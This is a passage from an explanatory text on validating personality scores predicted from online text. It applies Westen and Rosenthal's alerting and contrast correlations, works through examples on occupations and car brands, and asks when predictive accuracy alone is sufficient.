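Westen and Rosenthal offer two coefficients that measure how well the observed correlations match the expected ones. The simpler one, the alerting correlation, is the correlation between the two lists. It works like the column-vector correlation, except that one list holds the expected correlations instead of the questionnaire's results.

In the invented example, the expected correlations average −.02 and the observed ones .012. Subtracting these averages from each list, multiplying the results in pairs and adding them up gives .0228. The squared differences from the average add up to .0208 for the expected list and .0279 for the observed one, so

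r(alerting) = .0228 / √(.0208 × .0279) = .95

Westen and Rosenthal recommend first applying a transformation that stretches large correlations, but it makes no difference here.

The results for the separate outcomes are mixed, even though the coefficient is .95. With 5,000 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about .03. The results for missed payments, grades and height support the measure, and the result for smoking is inconclusive. The prediction for museum visits failed because their correlation of .08 is well above the limit of .04.

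The alerting correlation also depends on how the researchers code the outcomes. If they count payments made on time instead of missed payments, and not smoking instead of smoking, the data are the same except for two reversed signs, but the coefficient falls from .95 to .55. With the original coding, much of the fit came from getting the signs right. Coding every outcome so that the expected link is positive or zero gives a stricter test, and researchers need to choose the coding in advance.

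The correlations expected from the rival account, education, fit the observed ones better, with an alerting correlation of .96 in the original coding and .71 in the stricter one. Researchers who had registered only the predictions for conscientiousness might have reported the .95 without testing the rival account.

Westen and Rosenthal's own example has a similar weakness. They tested a new measure of histrionic personality in adolescents, using 266 clinicians' descriptions of patients. They predicted correlations of −.50 with avoidant, schizoid and schizotypal personality disorders. When they measured these disorders by counting symptoms, the correlations were −.07, −.13 and −.04. The alerting correlation across all ten disorders was still .96, because the measure correlated most highly with the disorders they had predicted it would.

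Their second coefficient, the contrast correlation, takes account of how large the observed correlations are. The calculation begins with a test statistic:

Z = Σλz × √[(N − 3) / (Σλ²(1 − m)h)]

Each λ is an expected correlation minus the average of the expected ones, and each z is an observed correlation after the transformation. N is the number of people, m is the median correlation among the outcomes, and h is a correction that is close to 1 when the links are weak. Researchers convert Z to the t value with the same *p*-value, and then to a correlation:

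r(contrast) = √[t² / (t² + N − 2)]

When Westen and Rosenthal divided their observed correlations by ten, the alerting correlation stayed at .96 but the contrast correlation fell from .80 to .10. The contrast correlation can therefore reveal that a measure is very weak even when its correlations follow the predicted pattern.

For predicted traits, a low contrast correlation is not necessarily a failure, because attenuation makes all the expected links small. If the outcomes in the invented example have a median correlation of .10 with one another, the contrast correlation is .17, but it would have been only .15 if every observed correlation had exactly matched its prediction. Researchers should calculate this exact-match value in advance and compare the result with it, not with 1.

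Neither coefficient measures how far the observed correlations are from the expected values. Westen and Rosenthal mention the average distance as a possible supplement, but think psychologists can seldom predict precisely enough to use it. Predicted traits are a partial exception, because earlier questionnaire studies and the known agreement give a specific expected correlation. In the example, the average distance is .032. Sampling error alone would produce about .011, and a score unrelated to any of the outcomes would give about .056. The model is therefore about midway between a perfect match with the predictions and a useless score.

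Furr and Heuckeroth (2019), in *The "Quantifying Construct Validity" Procedure*, describe the method as a systematic and objective way to compare correlations with prior hypotheses. They suggest that researchers have used it rarely, and sometimes inaccurately, because of doubts about its role in validation, confusion about its main concepts, and a lack of support in common statistical software. Their R package, *qcv* (2018), addresses the last of these. Its manual, *Quantifying Construct Validity*, lists a significance test for the alerting correlation, which Westen and Rosenthal typically did not test. That correlation can only be 1 or −1 with two outcomes, and with five it must exceed about .88 to be significant by the usual test.

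A high coefficient can also come from vague predictions. *An Independent Psychometric Evaluation of the PROMS Measure of Music Perception Skills* reports an alerting correlation of .90 for a musical test. The researchers predicted a correlation of zero with unrelated abilities and the highest correlation the test's reliability allowed with everything else. Because they used only these two values, the coefficient shows that related measures correlated more strongly than unrelated ones, but not whether any link had the right size. They could not calculate the contrast correlation because some participants had not completed all the measures.

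Westen and Rosenthal warn that even correct predictions may be poor evidence for a measure. A researcher could correctly predict that two questionnaires on different traits will correlate more strongly than two methods of measuring the same trait. The coefficient would be high, but it would show that the method affects the scores more than the trait does.

### Specifying a test on occupations

The Estonian questionnaire study provides most of the information needed to specify the expected links for occupations. The table shows how far actors and software developers are expected to differ from the population average, in standard deviations, for a model with an agreement of .40. The smallest difference that matters is half the expected difference. The last column shows how many people in the occupation are needed for an 80% chance of showing that the true difference exceeds this minimum, assuming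 a very large comparison group.

| Occupation and trait | Questionnaire difference | Expected for predicted trait | Smallest that matters | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors, neuroticism | .79 | .32 | .16 | 310 |
| Actors, extraversion | About .50 | .20 | .10 | 780 |
| Actors, openness | About .50 | .20 | .10 | 780 |
| Software developers, extraversion | −.51 | −.20 | −.10 | 780 |
| Software developers, agreeableness | .30 | .12 | .06 | 2,180 |

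Extraversion is the most useful trait here because actors should score above average and developers below it. A model that rates everyone on a particular website as outgoing would get the actors right and the developers wrong.

The evidence for the prediction about developers' agreeableness is weaker, because the Estonian, British and Twitter studies disagreed about which occupations have agreeable workers. The researchers should therefore register it as a secondary prediction and decide in advance that its failure alone won't count against the model.

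It also helps to set an upper limit on the expected difference. If 80% of the variance in questionnaire extraversion reflects the trait, even a perfect measure of the whole trait would put actors only about .56 standard deviations above average. A larger predicted difference could come from posts about auditions and opening nights, so the plan should require the differences to persist after researchers delete words that reveal the job. Researchers should also adjust both the questionnaire and predicted differences for age and sex so that the two are comparable.

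### Specifying a test on car brands

The expected links are much harder to specify for a comparison between BMW and Mercedes-Benz. No questionnaire data comparable to the occupational study show how the two brands' owners differ, and self-congruity theory does not specify what either brand is like. Someone could argue that BMW attracts extraverts because it is sporty, or that Mercedes does because it is a status symbol.

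Researchers can decide the direction of the prediction by first asking a separate group of consumers to rate BMW and Mercedes. If these people find BMW more exciting, researchers would predict that BMW owners score higher than Mercedes owners on excitement-seeking, a facet of extraversion. The theory supports no prediction for the other four traits, so researchers should label any results for them as exploratory.

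The expected link should be small. In the study of bank records, hundreds of spending measures combined correlated only .15 on average with the Big Five, so .10 is a generous guess for the link between a questionnaire trait and one choice between two similar luxury cars. If the predicted and questionnaire traits agree at .40, the expected link for the predicted trait is .04, or a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations between groups of equal size. Showing that such a link exceeds a minimum of .02 would take nearly 20,000 owners.

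The outcome should be registered ownership, and the model should not use any pages or posts about cars. Its predictions should be compared with those from age, sex, income and region together, which could easily predict the choice better than personality does. A second pair of brands that consumers rate as equally exciting would be a good control, because the owners of those two brands should not differ on the trait. If they differ as much as BMW and Mercedes owners do, brand image does not explain the difference.

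When even the brand ratings give no clear direction, the researchers can explore half the data, then register what they find as the prediction for the other half. This protects against chance findings but not against an error that affects both halves alike, so data from another country or a different source of text would make a better second test.

### When is prediction enough?

Revelle and Garner (2024), in *Revisiting old ideas for scale construction*, say that personality researchers made a mistake in the mid-1950s when they turned from predicting behaviour to measuring constructs, because this made the field less useful. Stachl and colleagues note that some scholars regard predicting new cases as a central goal of science.

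Cronbach and Meehl accepted that some tests need only predict an outcome. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something that matters in the job. The correlation, with a description of the people and conditions, is then enough. Questions about what the test measures arise only when someone claims that it measures a trait.

The same applies to a score computed from posts or essays. A college that wants to predict graduation needs evidence that its score predicts graduation among new applicants, and it must keep checking as applicants and their writing change. It doesn't need evidence that the score measures conscientiousness, but without that evidence, "graduation score" is a more accurate name than "conscientiousness." Training the model directly on graduation would probably also work better, as the study of college essays found.

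This argument fails when people use the score to predict an outcome it hasn't been tested on. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a counsellor who must predict how a client will behave in a new situation. The counsellor relies on what psychologists know about anxiety in general, and that knowledge applies only if the test measures anxiety.

Many commercial uses are like the counsellor's. Stachl and colleagues note that recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have little information about new users. Personality scores could help, because researchers already know something about the preferences that go with each trait. But this practical use still depends on what the score measures. If a score labelled "openness" mainly reflects age, what researchers know about open people's tastes will lead to poor suggestions.

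Bleidorn and Hopwood always ask for more than prediction, because they also want machine-built measures to improve theories of personality. Some of their nine recommendations concern the features a model uses. Experts should judge which features fit the trait, such as a Like for "Cheerleading" as a sign of extraversion, and which are surprising, such as a Like for "Getting Money" as a sign of low neuroticism. Surprising features are less likely to work in new samples, but those that do may reveal something new about the trait. Other recommendations concern reliability, tests in different populations, and models that avoid using the same features for several traits.

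They also recommend comparing how predicted and questionnaire traits correlate with outside variables, and cite Westen and Rosenthal's method for doing so. In narcissism research, such comparisons showed that rival questionnaires had different correlates because they reflected different theories of narcissism. A mismatch between the correlates of predicted and questionnaire traits can therefore reveal a problem with how the trait is conceived, as well as with the model.

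A 2020 review by Tay and colleagues starts from the standards of personality assessment. Novikov and colleagues, who followed its approach, took from it the principle that researchers should examine several kinds of psychometric validity in addition to accuracy. Tay and colleagues thus agree with Bleidorn and Hopwood that agreement with a questionnaire is not enough, but Bleidorn and Hopwood also want unexpected results to change the theory.

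That ambition makes advance specification more important, because if researchers can revise the trait's definition after every surprise, no result can count against them. Yet none of the nine recommendations requires them to write down the expected correlations first. Novikov and colleagues found the same gap in studies that interpret the words or Likes behind a prediction. Those words and Likes are hard to use as evidence of validity because nobody had said which ones to expect. Researchers can pursue the ambition and still specify links in advance by registering their predictions for one sample, revising the theory where those predictions fail, and testing the revised version on people whose scores they have not yet seen.
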